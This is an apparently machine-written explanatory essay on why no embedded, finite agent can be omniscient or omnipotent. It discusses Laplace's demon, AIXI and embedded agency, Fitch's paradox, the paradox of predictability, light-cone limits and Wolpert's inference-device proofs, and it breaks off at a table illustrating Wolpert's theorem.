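# Why no finite mind can know or do everything

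## Omniscience, omnipotence and the agent inside the world

Omniscience is knowing everything, and omnipotence is being able to do anything. Philosophers have mostly discussed them as attributes of God, and still disagree about whether either idea is consistent. Physicists, logicians and computer scientists have asked the narrower question of whether something that is part of the universe, with a limited body in a particular place, could have either property. The usual answer is no, but the reasons differ in strength. Some are theorems, some are philosophical arguments that an opponent can resist, and some are estimates that hold only if current physics is correct.

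### The two definitions

Strict omniscience is knowledge of every truth, including every truth about the future and about oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition: S is omniscient if, for every proposition p, S knows p whenever p is true. The definition doesn't need to add that S knows which propositions are false, because when a proposition is false, it is true that it is false, and S knows that truth too. Some philosophers of religion defend a narrower omniscience. Richard Swinburne does not require an omniscient being to know future free actions, and Peter Geach held that beyond present trends and tendencies there is no future to know. If Geach is right, the strict definition stands but covers less, because it applies only to truths.

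Omnipotence can be defined as the ability to bring about any logically possible state of affairs. This definition doesn't require the ability to make a square circle, but it is still too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* lists several possible states of affairs that an omnipotent agent could not bring about. One is that a raindrop fell, since no one can now cause a past event. Another is that a snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists. An ordinary agent might be able to bring this about, but an omnipotent agent could not, because its own existence would make the second part false. A common solution is to define omnipotence as maximal power, meaning power that no other being could exceed.

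It is easy to show that a physical agent is not omnipotent in the literal sense, because nothing could be. The arguments worth having are about tasks that are logically possible but that an agent with a body cannot do. According to the same entry, power is ability plus opportunity, so a being with every skill is not omnipotent if circumstances prevent it from using them. This matters for an agent with a body because circumstances largely determine what it can do.

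### Laplace's intellect

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known description of an all-knowing mind in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in the universe. (Predicting motion also requires the velocities.) If it could also analyse all that data, it could use one formula to describe the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atoms, and it would know both the past and the future. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a faint idea of such a mind, but he expected human beings to stay infinitely far from it.

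Laplace's intellect is not quite omniscient. It starts from the state of the world at one instant and computes the rest, so it depends on determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. If the laws leave something to chance, the intellect could know every present fact and still have to guess about the future. It also only observes and calculates, so Laplace's picture has no bearing on omnipotence unless the intellect is given the power to act.

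Determinism and predictability are different, though Laplace's image makes them easy to confuse. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a deterministic world may be unpredictable for everyone who lives in it, while parts of a world with some chance in it may be highly predictable. It also states that no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like ours, finite or even infinite, could have the computing power to predict the actual future. That claim combines several arguments with different premises, all of which concern a predictor inside the world. Laplace's intellect makes most sense as an observer outside the world, whose predictions are not events in it and change nothing there.

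### AIXI and Emmy

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, one that learns and makes decisions from outside its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes. It discards programs that fail to reproduce the history so far and gives each remaining program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then averages over these programs to find the course of action with the highest expected total reward, takes the first action, and repeats the process.

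AIXI is uncomputable, although every environment on its list is a program, because some of the candidate programs never finish and there is no general method for identifying which ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic because AIXI is made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him.

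Demski and Garrabrant contrast their player, Alexei, with a robot called Emmy, who is an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the world she models and acts on. On their account, such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts like those of everything around it. It is also harder to explain how she makes choices. Alexei can treat the game as a function and compare what each button would do. But Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world, and if she knows herself well enough to predict it with certainty, the alternatives have probability zero, so a standard calculation of what would follow from one of them divides zero by zero.

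If AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, that environment is uncomputable and so is not on AIXI's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that every guarantee that assumes the true environment is on the list then stops applying. AIXI would not necessarily fail. Demski and Garrabrant note that its predictions would still be only a bounded amount worse than those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. However, the known results about its actions do require the true environment to be on the list.

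Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, which is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They proved that even in about the simplest environment possible, one that returns the agent's last action to it, there are sequences of actions for which the predictor never settles on this rule. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also restores learning in deterministic environments. A more elaborate repair uses reflective oracles, which let agents reason about others of their own kind by randomising wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. The AIXI literature therefore shows that a theory of ideal minds needs work before it applies to embedded ones, but it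 does not by itself set a limit on what Emmy can know.

### What a body brings with it

The limits come from four plainer facts about having a body.

An agent's body has finitely many parts, and everything it remembers or computes has to be some arrangement of them. Since the agent is smaller than the world it lives in, it cannot store that world in full detail. The problem is worse because the agent is part of the world, so a full model of the world would also have to include a model of the agent.

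An observer with a body is in one place and cannot see what has not yet reached it, which limits what it can predict. In an example from the Encyclopedia's entry on determinism, Mary looks up, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, that starlight was still outside the solar system. To predict Mary's evening from the facts at that time, an observer would need to know the state of everything within a light-month of her. This limit depends on a physical fact that nobody knew in Laplace's day, that influences have a top speed.

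A body also needs energy, which a brain or computer has to draw from its surroundings. The supply near any one place is limited, and so is the rate at which the agent can collect energy and get rid of waste heat.

Finally, an embedded agent's predictions are events in the world, so other things can react to them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants an accurate map of a road still under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently. Any map this person draws will be wrong, whereas a predictor outside the world could draw a correct one and keep it where the builders can't see it.

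An agent inside the world would be finite and causally involved in it under almost any laws of nature, so logic and mathematics are most useful for arguing from these two features. Arguments from the agent's location and energy depend on actual physics and are as secure as that physics.

### Three puzzles that need no body

Some well-known objections to omniscience and omnipotence would apply as much to a pure spirit as to a robot, so they are poor evidence about how having a body limits an agent.

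The oldest paradox of omnipotence is whether an omnipotent agent can make a stone too heavy for it to move. If it can, there is something it cannot move, and if it cannot, there is something it cannot make. The main reply depends on whether the agent could ever lose its power. If it could not, then "a stone that this agent cannot move" describes an impossible object, like a shapeless cube, and omnipotence does not require making impossible objects. If it could, then the agent can make the stone, move it, and later give up its omnipotence and be unable to move it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *What God Cannot Do*, Swinburne objected that George Mavrodes's version of the reply assumes that some being is omnipotent, when the paradox is supposed to test whether omnipotence is coherent. That objection is fair if the reply is meant to prove coherence. But a defence does not have to prove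 that, because whoever claims to have found a contradiction has to show that the stone is possible, and the paradox does not show this.

Frederic Fitch published the second puzzle in 1963, following a proof that Alonzo Church had sent him as an anonymous referee in 1945. Bjerring (2011), in *Review of Joe Salerno's (ed) New Essays on the Knowability Paradox*, gives an example. Suppose that a fly lost a wing somewhere in the Great Sandy Desert of Australia one day in April 1444, and that nobody ever knows it. Then the statement "the fly lost its wing there, and nobody ever knows that it did" is true, but no one can know it. Anyone who knew it would know its first half, that the fly lost the wing. They would also know its second half, and since people can only know what is true, nobody would know that the fly lost the wing, which is a contradiction. The proof needs few assumptions, chiefly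 that knowing two things together means knowing each of them and that knowledge implies truth.

Fitch's proof has a narrow target, the doctrine that every truth can be known. Anyone who holds that doctrine has to conclude that every truth is known. The proof starts from a truth that nobody ever knows, so it does not apply if an omniscient being exists. Nor does it make the fact about the fly unknowable, because a witness could have seen it, and then the second half of the statement would have been false. The main reply on behalf of the doctrine comes from Timothy Williamson, who proposed in 1982 that its defenders adopt intuitionistic logic, in which "it is not the case that nobody knows p" does not imply "somebody knows p". This blocks the last step of the proof. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains, these defenders must still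 accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. On that view, if nobody ever knows that the fly lost its wing, then it did not lose it. Most philosophers find the reply unsatisfying on its own.

The third puzzle grew out of a story by the philosopher John Perry (1979), in which he follows a trail of spilt sugar around a supermarket before he realises that the torn bag is in his own cart. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would not explain why he then stops, because he could believe that without knowing that he is John Perry. Grim (2000), in *The Being That Knew Too Much*, uses this to argue against omniscience. When Grim knows "I am making a mess", others can know that Patrick Grim is making a mess, or that the man in the mirror is, but neither is the same as what Grim knows. An omniscient being would have to know at least everything that Grim knows, so no being other than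 Grim could be omniscient.

Perry himself gave the main reply, and Steven Boër and William Lycan gave a different form of it. They hold that Grim and the onlooker know the same fact and differ only in how they hold or express it. Grim answers that a person who recognises himself in the mirror has plainly learned something. Nagasawa, in *Divine omniscience and knowledge de se*, argues from two principles about divine attributes that Grim's conclusion does not follow. Cappelen and Dever (2017) deny that thoughts containing "I" are essential for explaining action. That would remove one of Grim's grounds, but not his point that someone can know the one thing without knowing the other. Another option is to write perspective into the definition of omniscience, so that an omniscient being must know that "I am making a mess" is true from Grim's position but need not occupy that position. This option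 seems better, because it accepts Grim's observation and leaves the omniscient being with all the information about how the world is.

### Two ways of not being able to know

Three people sit in a room without mirrors, each wearing a hat. Each person can see the other two hats but not their own, so every hat is visible to at least one person. A fourth hat locked in a box would be hidden from all three.

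The same difference appears in the arguments about knowledge. If for every agent there is something it cannot know, the unknowable truth may vary from agent to agent. The claim that there is something no agent can know is stronger, because it requires a single truth that is unknowable to all of them. In symbols, with a for agents and t for truths, the weaker claim begins ∀a∃t and the stronger one ∃t∀a. The stronger claim implies the weaker, but inferring the stronger from the weaker is a fallacy.

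Another of Grim's arguments has the weaker form. Take the sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence". If Ann believes it, it is false and she has a false belief. If she does not, it is true and she has missed a truth. Either way she is not omniscient. But if Ann does not believe it, Ben can notice this and know that the sentence is true. Grim observes that one can construct such a sentence for any being, so there is one for Ben too. Some logicians avoid the problem by forbidding words such as "true" to apply to the sentence in which they occur. Grim replies that this leaves no single notion of truth for an omniscient being to have mastered. The supermarket argument also has the weaker form, since each truth expressed with "I" has at least one knower, and so does David Wolpert's proof that every knower in a universe misses something. Fitch's argument has the stronger form because, if nobody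 ever knows about the fly, nobody can know the statement that records this.

An argument's form determines what it rules out. The weaker form shows that no agent is omniscient, but every truth might still be known to some agent, and Ann and Ben might each know the truths the other misses. If they share their knowledge so thoroughly that the pair counts as an agent, the argument applies to the pair too, and the pair is not omniscient either.

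### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Measuring how much an agent knows requires a unit, and information theory provides one, the bit. One bit is the amount of uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes when both answers are equally likely. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin and covers it, the uncertainty about which face is up is one bit.

Entropy extends this to any set of possible outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 1 bit for the fair coin, but only about 0.47 bits for a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, because someone who guesses heads is usually right.

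Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is given by I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a witness glimpses the fair coin and names the correct face nine times in ten. A listener who hears the report still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the mutual information between report and coin is about 0.53 bits.

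Laplace used two throws of a coin to illustrate probability, and the example works here too. The four possible results are equally likely, so the entropy is two bits. Suppose someone reports only whether heads came up at least once. The answer "no" has a probability of one in four and leaves no uncertainty, because both throws must have been tails. The answer "yes" leaves three equally likely results, which is log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average about 1.19 bits remain, so the report provides about 0.81 bits of information.

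Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so an embodied agent with one bit of memory can store at most one bit about the two throws, however it uses that memory. Mutual information measures correlation, so it can be high even when beliefs are wrong. If a witness names the wrong face every time, the reports still share a full bit with the coin, and a listener who knows this can recover the right answer by reversing them.

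## Why a predictor inside the world can be defeated by its own predictions

A simple machine that receives a prediction of what it will do and then does the opposite can defeat an embedded predictor, however much the predictor knows. The predictor is then in the same position as the witness who always names the wrong face of the coin. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because such a machine is easy to build even in a deterministic world, where it seems that someone who knew enough could predict everything.

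### A machine that does the opposite

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a deterministic universe in which one part, the predictor, has to say what another part will do. At time t₀, the predictor is asked about an action, A, that takes place at t₂. A is either 0 or 1, like a vote against or for a proposal in a referendum. At t₁, between t₀ and t₂, the predictor has to write its prediction, P, on a slip of paper. The prediction is correct if P = A.

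They then assume that the predicted system learns what is on the slip before it acts and always does the opposite, so A = not-P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which has no solution. If the predictor writes 0, the system does 1, and vice versa.

A counterpredictive device does the opposite of any prediction it receives, and it needs neither intelligence nor free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". A short computer program could do the same. Every step in the box's operation follows from the laws of nature, so determinism doesn't rule out such a device.

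Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. Then P = 0 and A = 1, and anyone who knows the arrangement, including the predictor, can work out both numbers in advance. The predictor can also work out that writing 1 would fail, because the system would then do 0. More information about the system would therefore not help it write a correct prediction.

An observer outside the universe has no such difficulty. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish external from embedded predictability, and determinism guarantees only the first. They explain the difference by counting equations and unknowns. If U₀ is the state of the universe at t₀, the laws fix both the prediction, P = g(U₀), and the action, A = h(U₀), where g and h are functions. The external predictor makes a separate prediction, P*, which is not an event in the universe and must equal A. This gives three equations in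 three unknowns, and in the default case the solution is P = 0, A = 1 and P* = 1. For the embedded predictor, the third equation is P = A, which adds no unknown. The first two equations already fix P and A, and nothing guarantees that they are equal.

Letting a system see a prediction does not always make the prediction false. The system might do whatever the prediction says, and then the predictor could not go wrong. If the action depends on the prediction through some function f, the predictor needs a prediction P for which P = f(P). Rummens and Cuypers expect such values to be exceptional, which seems too pessimistic. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but her share falls by 0.2 points for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, because some of her supporters stay at home. A pollster who publishes 60 will be wrong, because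 the candidate will then get 58. A pollster who publishes 58⅓ will be right. At least one such forecast always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast and both stay between 0 and 100. The counterpredictive device is different because it jumps between two outputs with nothing in between.

### Why faster computing does not help

The puzzle grew out of arguments about physics and free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a physical predictor cannot predict its own future. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper relied on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent set of axioms leaves some arithmetical statements undecided if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a program could list it. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic. His example was a computer that must predict whether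 it will be able to answer a Gödelian question about its own consistency. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

From 1960 Donald MacKay applied the idea to human choice. If someone learns a prediction of their own choice, their brain changes, so the prediction no longer describes the brain that makes the choice. MacKay inferred that a choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even if the brain is as mechanical as a clock. He counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true when the person heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false, which is hard to accept. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans criticised MacKay in 1970 and pointed out that a computer could be counterpredictive too.

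In Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the person doesn't need to be shown the prediction on a slip of paper. He has the same information as the predictor and can calculate equally well, so he works out the prediction himself and does the opposite. Scriven called this an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. He thought it showed that the information either implies a false prediction or implies nothing about the choice. But the information can imply that the person will make a particular choice even though the predictor cannot announce this without changing the result.

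Scriven's version also made the contest look like a race, because the predictor might secretly revise its prediction to allow for the person's reaction, the person might then allow for the revision, and so on. So Lewis and Richardson in 1966 and I. J. Good in 1971 discussed who could calculate faster. Rummens and Cuypers consider three cases. If both sides take time over each step, the faster one wins, and a designer can always choose a faster device. If both are infinitely fast, the answer flips between 0 and 1 and never settles. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can wait until the other side has no time left to react, but by then it is hardly predicting.

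The deadline at t₁ prevents the predictor from waiting. In an example that Takács adapts from Richard Holton, a superintelligent machine has to say which of a device's two bulbs, red or blue, will light at noon. It has unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the universe, including what the device is for. It must answer at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A small circuit then detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb. The circuit calculates nothing and has a full minute to work, so making the machine faster would not help. Ismael emphasises that the order of cause and effect is what matters. The prediction is one of the causes of the light, so it has to come first.

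### Is the source of the paradox computability?

Victor Gijsbers disagrees with this diagnosis. He traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose there were such a program. Someone could then write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself halt, and then does the opposite. The second program would run for ever if the prediction was that it would halt, and halt if the prediction was that it wouldn't, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

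According to Takács, Gijsbers holds that a predictor fails in the same way whenever the predicted system can run the predictor's own method. The system applies the method to itself and does the opposite of the result, so nobody has to reveal a prediction to it. The predictor would fail even from outside the universe, because the same method gives the same result there.

Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that undecidability explains every case. In some examples everyone can work out exactly what will happen. If the predictor gives no answer or picks a number by a randomising procedure, it still fails to predict correctly, but an observer who knows the procedure can foresee the result. He also argues that Gijsbers's example depends on artificial conditions. The system in that example cannot detect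 that an external predictor exists, so it contradicts the prediction only by accident, and it could not react if the predictor switched to another method.

Rummens seems to be right about any device with a deadline. A circuit that has to light a bulb by noon can complete only a finite number of steps before then. If the laws are computable, someone with more time could follow those steps and see which bulb lights. Turing's result is about programs that might run for ever. Ismael makes a related point against Seth Lloyd, who uses the halting problem to explain why people feel free. She argues that even a solution to the halting problem would not let people predict their own decisions reliably, because they could treat the prediction as a reason to decide differently.

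Rummens concedes that external predictability is not well defined, since nobody has settled what powers an observer outside the universe would have, and he suggests that it may be best to drop the concept. The default case doesn't depend on the concept, because an ordinary bystander can also predict that the system will do 1, as long as the system never sees the prediction.

Other critics doubt that the paradox has anything to do with determinism. In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) point out that it can arise without deterministic laws. An all-knowing being might receive information from the future instead of calculating it, and the device would still contradict whatever the being announced. They also argue that it makes no sense to say that I correctly predict you will have eggs for breakfast and that, because you hear my prediction, you will not have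 them. They conclude that an embedded system able to predict everything might still be possible.

Takács draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the paradox refutes scientific determinism. She uses this term, as Popper did, for the doctrine that scientific methods could in principle calculate every event in advance. The paradox is a problem for that doctrine if the predictor has to be inside the world and announce its results, but not for the simpler thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix the future, because the device conforms to that thesis throughout.

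### Keeping the answer private

The paradox is a weak argument against omniscience, for a reason Rummens gives in a note. If the embedded predictor has worked out that the system will do 1, it has stored this result in its memory. The stored result is a physical event inside the universe, and it is true. It becomes false only if the predictor reveals it.

Strict omniscience means knowing every truth, and this predictor has not missed any. Its limit is on what it can do, since it can't announce a correct prediction to a counterpredictive device, which does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. This limit is consistent even with omnipotence, because it is logically impossible for a working device of this kind to receive a correct prediction.

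Takács replies that a predictor cannot hide a prediction about itself from itself. She adapts MacKay's example to a man called Peter, who uses a computer with complete data about his brain to find out what he will decide. Reading the prediction changes his brain, so the prediction was about a brain in a different state. If he corrects for the change and reads the new prediction, his brain changes again. But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he reads that he will order coffee, and he likes coffee, he will probably order it. The argument works if Peter is contrary, in which case he cannot know some of his decisions in advance.

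A better way to strengthen the paradox is to have the device read the predictor's stored belief about the device and, at t₁, set itself to do the opposite. Any belief the predictor has about the outcome at that moment is then false. The predictor could keep a second record elsewhere, but a more thorough device could read that too. An embedded mind has to store its beliefs in some physical form, so for any such mind there could be a device whose action it cannot know beforehand. This version threatens what a predictor can know as well as what it can say. However, it only shows that such a device is possible, and a predictor loses no knowledge in a world where nobody has built one.

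Even then, the argument has the weaker of the two forms in the example of the hats. Rummens and Cuypers say they have found a single event that no embedded predictor could predict, however powerful, but this is true only of a machine that takes the predictor's place at the slip of paper. If Ann has to write the prediction, Ben can watch her write 0 and conclude that the device will do 1. Someone could build another device to defeat Ben, but Ann could then predict that one.

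Ismael's *The Open Universe* gives an example that needs no special device. Programmers fill a computer with every known fact and ask whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If the computer displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. Any other computer could answer correctly, and so could this one at another time. If the programmers decided that statements about the display are neither true nor false, they would have to say the same of statements about a camera's recording of the screen or a witness's report of what it showed.

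Ismael calls this effect interference, and it happens to some degree whenever a system acts in the world it is trying to describe. It is often too small to matter. An astronomer's calculations exert some gravitational pull on Jupiter, but astronomers can ignore it when predicting the planet's orbit. In social life the effects can be large, because published forecasts change who votes and investors trade on one another's predictions.

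Interference can also make predictions come true. If someone asks the computer what it is about to display, any answer it gives will be correct. Ismael thinks decisions work like this. Someone who asks herself what she will decide cannot get the answer wrong, because whatever she settles on is the decision. She can choose the answer for its effects and needs no evidence for it in advance.

### The facts that arrive too late

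Ismael argues that no part of the universe can have information that fixes the future, which is a stronger claim than that a predictor cannot announce a correct answer. If some part could have this information, someone could use it to set up a chain of events that prevented that future. Something would always have to go wrong with the attempt, like the banana peel on which a time traveller slips every time he tries to kill his grandfather. Ordinary deterministic physics contains no rule that guarantees such accidents.

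The default case weakens this motivation, because a predictor that knows the answer and writes 0 anyway needs no lucky accident. But her argument about information can hold without the paradox and would also apply to private predictions.

Ismael begins with Newtonian physics. Suppose an observer has a list of everything that has happened everywhere they have looked, and wants to know where a rolling marble will be in one second. The list and the laws of physics are not enough to determine this, because another marble that is not on the list could be about to hit the first one. That marble could be any distance away, since Newtonian physics sets no maximum speed. The list and the laws determine the future only when combined with the fact that nothing else exists. Ismael argues that no observer inside the world can establish that fact, because no number of items on the list would imply that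 the list is complete.

Ismael's argument assumes that knowing something requires evidence that guarantees it. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that by this standard nobody could know that no gold cube anywhere has a mass above 100 million kilograms. Most people would say that good evidence is enough for knowledge. He also describes a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off depending on their neighbours, but with clearly marked edges. An inhabitant could explore the whole grid, use the laws to reconstruct its complete state at some past moment, and apparently know that nothing was missing. The argument therefore depends on what kind of universe the observer lives in.

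Dorst's main objection is that the predictor doesn't need knowledge. It could collect its facts, guess that they are complete, and happen to be right. If it also calculates correctly and announces the result, the paradox returns, and Ismael has not explained what prevents the guess from being right. Dorst finds it mysterious that a device in the future could guarantee that a guess about the past is wrong. He prefers Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are a summary of everything that ever happens. The predictor's guess about the laws then helps determine what the laws are, and the device ensures that they turn out differently from the guess. But as Dorst acknowledges, this works only if the future does not exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

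A simpler answer does not require the future to influence anything. The past state that the predictor is guessing about also led to the guess, the calculation and the device. Such a state can lead to a correct guess, but not to a correct guess followed by all three of a correct calculation, an honest announcement and a working device. So if the device works, a predictor that guesses right will miscalculate, fail to finish the calculation, or announce something other than its result.

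Ismael's argument is stronger in relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. An event can be affected only by what lies in its past light cone, which contains every place and time from which light, or anything slower, could have reached it. If Takács's superintelligent machine is next to the bulbs and the Sun produces a flare at 11:51, the flare's light takes a little over eight minutes to arrive and reaches the room at about 11:59 and 20 seconds. The machine pressed its button at 11:59 and could not have known about the flare, but the flare's radiation could still affect the circuit before noon.

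At any moment before the prediction, the region that can influence the bulbs by noon extends 18 million kilometres further in every direction than the region that can influence the machine by 11:59, because light travels that far in a minute. An observer closer to the Sun would have seen the flare sooner but would have seen events on the opposite side of the Earth later. In the flat space-time of special relativity, nobody can learn of everything that might affect an event until the event happens. The universe can still be deterministic, in that its complete state at one time can fix everything that follows, but no single place receives all of that state in time to predict the event.

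This limit goes further than the paradox. It applies even if the predictor tells nobody its prediction, and even if the thing predicted is an ordinary clock rather than a counterpredictive device. It is also a logically stronger limit on advance knowledge, because it applies to bystanders too. Ben can know what Ann's device will do if he assumes that nothing unexpected will reach it, but neither he nor Ann can be certain of that.

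The limit rules out certainty, but the remaining uncertainty can be very small. If there is one chance in ten thousand that something unforeseen will stop a clock in the next minute, an observer who knows this has only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether it will keep running. An agent could be this close to certain about many things. Strict omniscience still requires knowing them, and someone who thinks good evidence is enough for knowledge could say the agent does know them.

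Ismael goes further and concludes that events outside an observer's past light cone are not yet fixed from where the observer stands. She compares distant parts of space to the future in this respect. Relativity does not require this reading, because one can equally think of all events, past and future, as parts of a single four-dimensional whole. Either way, the light cones limit what the observer can know. If "not yet fixed" meant that there was no truth about these events, the case against omniscience would be weaker, because an observer ignorant of them would not be missing any truths.

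## Wolpert's proof that every knower in a universe misses something

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert (2007) showed that whatever the laws of a universe are, anything in it that answers yes-or-no questions has at least one question it cannot answer correctly. He also showed that two such things cannot both reliably work out each other's answers, as long as neither one's preparations restrict the other's. His proof does not need relativity, as the argument from light cones does, or a machine that reacts to a prediction, as the paradox of predictability does.

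### Observation, prediction and memory as one process

Wolpert starts with U, the set of all histories that the laws of nature allow. Each history, u, covers the whole universe from beginning to end, so it includes everything that any agent does or thinks. A physical quantity is a function on U. For example, the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon on a particular day is a function, Γ, whose value is "clear" in some histories and "cloudy" in the others.

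An inference device is a pair of functions on U, written (X, Y). X is the setup, which covers everything someone arranges to get an answer, including the choice of question. Y is the conclusion, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Wolpert requires Y to take each value somewhere in U but assumes nothing about how X and Y are related.

A probe is a question of the form "Does Γ have this value?" Formally, it is a function f that equals +1 for exactly one possible value of Γ and −1 for all the others. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every probe f, it has a setup x such that

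Y(u) = f(Γ(u)) for every history u in which X(u) = x.

So whichever value someone asks about, there has to be a way of setting up the device that guarantees a correct answer.

Observing, predicting and remembering all fit this definition. To observe the noon sky, a scientist points a camera at it and looks at the picture afterwards. To predict it, she programs a computer in the morning and reads the output before noon. To remember it, she searches an archive in the evening. Each time she prepares some equipment, has a question in mind and ends up with an answer, and all of these are facts about the history of the universe. The three cases differ only in the order of events, and the definition does not mention time. Wolpert also extends the definition to devices that control things.

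Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a small example with only three possible histories.

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 answers the question "Is Γ equal to 1?" It leaves open whether the history is a or c, and the conclusion is correct in both, as in an ordinary observation. Setup 2 answers "Is Γ equal to 2?" in a stranger way, because it occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1, so the answer "no" must be correct.

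Weak inference is a low standard. A device can meet it by accident, or because its setup happens to rule out the value in question, and it doesn't have to understand what it is answering. This makes weak inference a poor definition of knowledge but useful for proving limits, because a device that can't meet it can't meet any stricter standard that includes it.

### Why no device infers its own conclusion

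Suppose the quantity Γ is the device's own conclusion, Y. The two probes are then "Is your answer yes?" and "Is your answer no?" The correct reply to the second is yes when Y = −1 and no when Y = +1, so f(Y) = −Y. To answer it correctly, the device would need a setup that guarantees Y = −Y. No history satisfies this equation, because Y is always +1 or −1, so no device weakly infers its own conclusion.

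The question "Is your answer yes?" causes no trouble, as with Ismael's computer, but a device has to handle both questions to infer Y.

The troublesome question does not have to mention the device. Imagine a deterministic universe in which two different states never develop into the same state, and a computer that displays "yes" or "no" at 11:00. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the display showed "yes" at 11:00. "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" sounds like a question about the positions and speeds of particles at noon, but the universe will be outside H exactly when the computer displays "no" at 11:00, so the computer always answers wrongly.

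More time or computing power would not help, and neither would putting the correct answer into the program, because in any history where the program contains the correct answer, the display shows the opposite. The same construction works for the past. If H is the set of states at noon yesterday that lead to "yes" on the display, the computer cannot correctly answer whether the universe was outside H then, even with a complete record of yesterday.

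If other intellects answered the questions that Laplace's intellect could not, the team would still miss something. Wolpert points out that the whole team is also an inference device, so the same proof applies to it.

If Y is the agent's stored belief and not what it displays, the agent can't escape the proof by keeping its answer private. However, the proof applies to one conclusion at a time. An agent with two memory cells could use the second to store the opposite of the first. The second cell would then correctly answer "Is the first cell's answer no?", though it could not answer the same question about itself. A moment later, the agent could read both cells. So the proof shows that an agent cannot get a particular fact right in a particular answer, but the agent may be able to learn that fact soon afterwards.

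### Two devices that cannot infer each other

Suppose Ann and Ben each have an inference device, with conclusions Y₁ and Y₂. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one occurs together with every setup of the other in at least one history. If their devices are distinguishable, Ann's choice of setup never restricts Ben's. Wolpert says such devices have "free will" in a limited sense. This is compatible with determinism, because U can contain many deterministic histories that start from different states.

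Wolpert's Theorem 1 states that two distinguishable devices cannot weakly infer each other. If Ann's device infers Ben's conclusion, Y₂, it has a setup for the question "Is Ben's answer yes?" that guarantees that its own conclusion, Y₁, equals Y₂. If Ben's device infers Ann's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "Is Ann's answer no?" that guarantees that Y₂ = −Y₁. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

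Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at every location, each with its spin pointing up or down. A history consists of one location and the two spins there. The purple device's setup is the row and its conclusion is the purple spin, with up meaning yes. The yellow device's setup is the column and its conclusion is the yellow spin. Here is a grid with two rows and two columns.

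| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple down, yellow up | purple up, yellow down |

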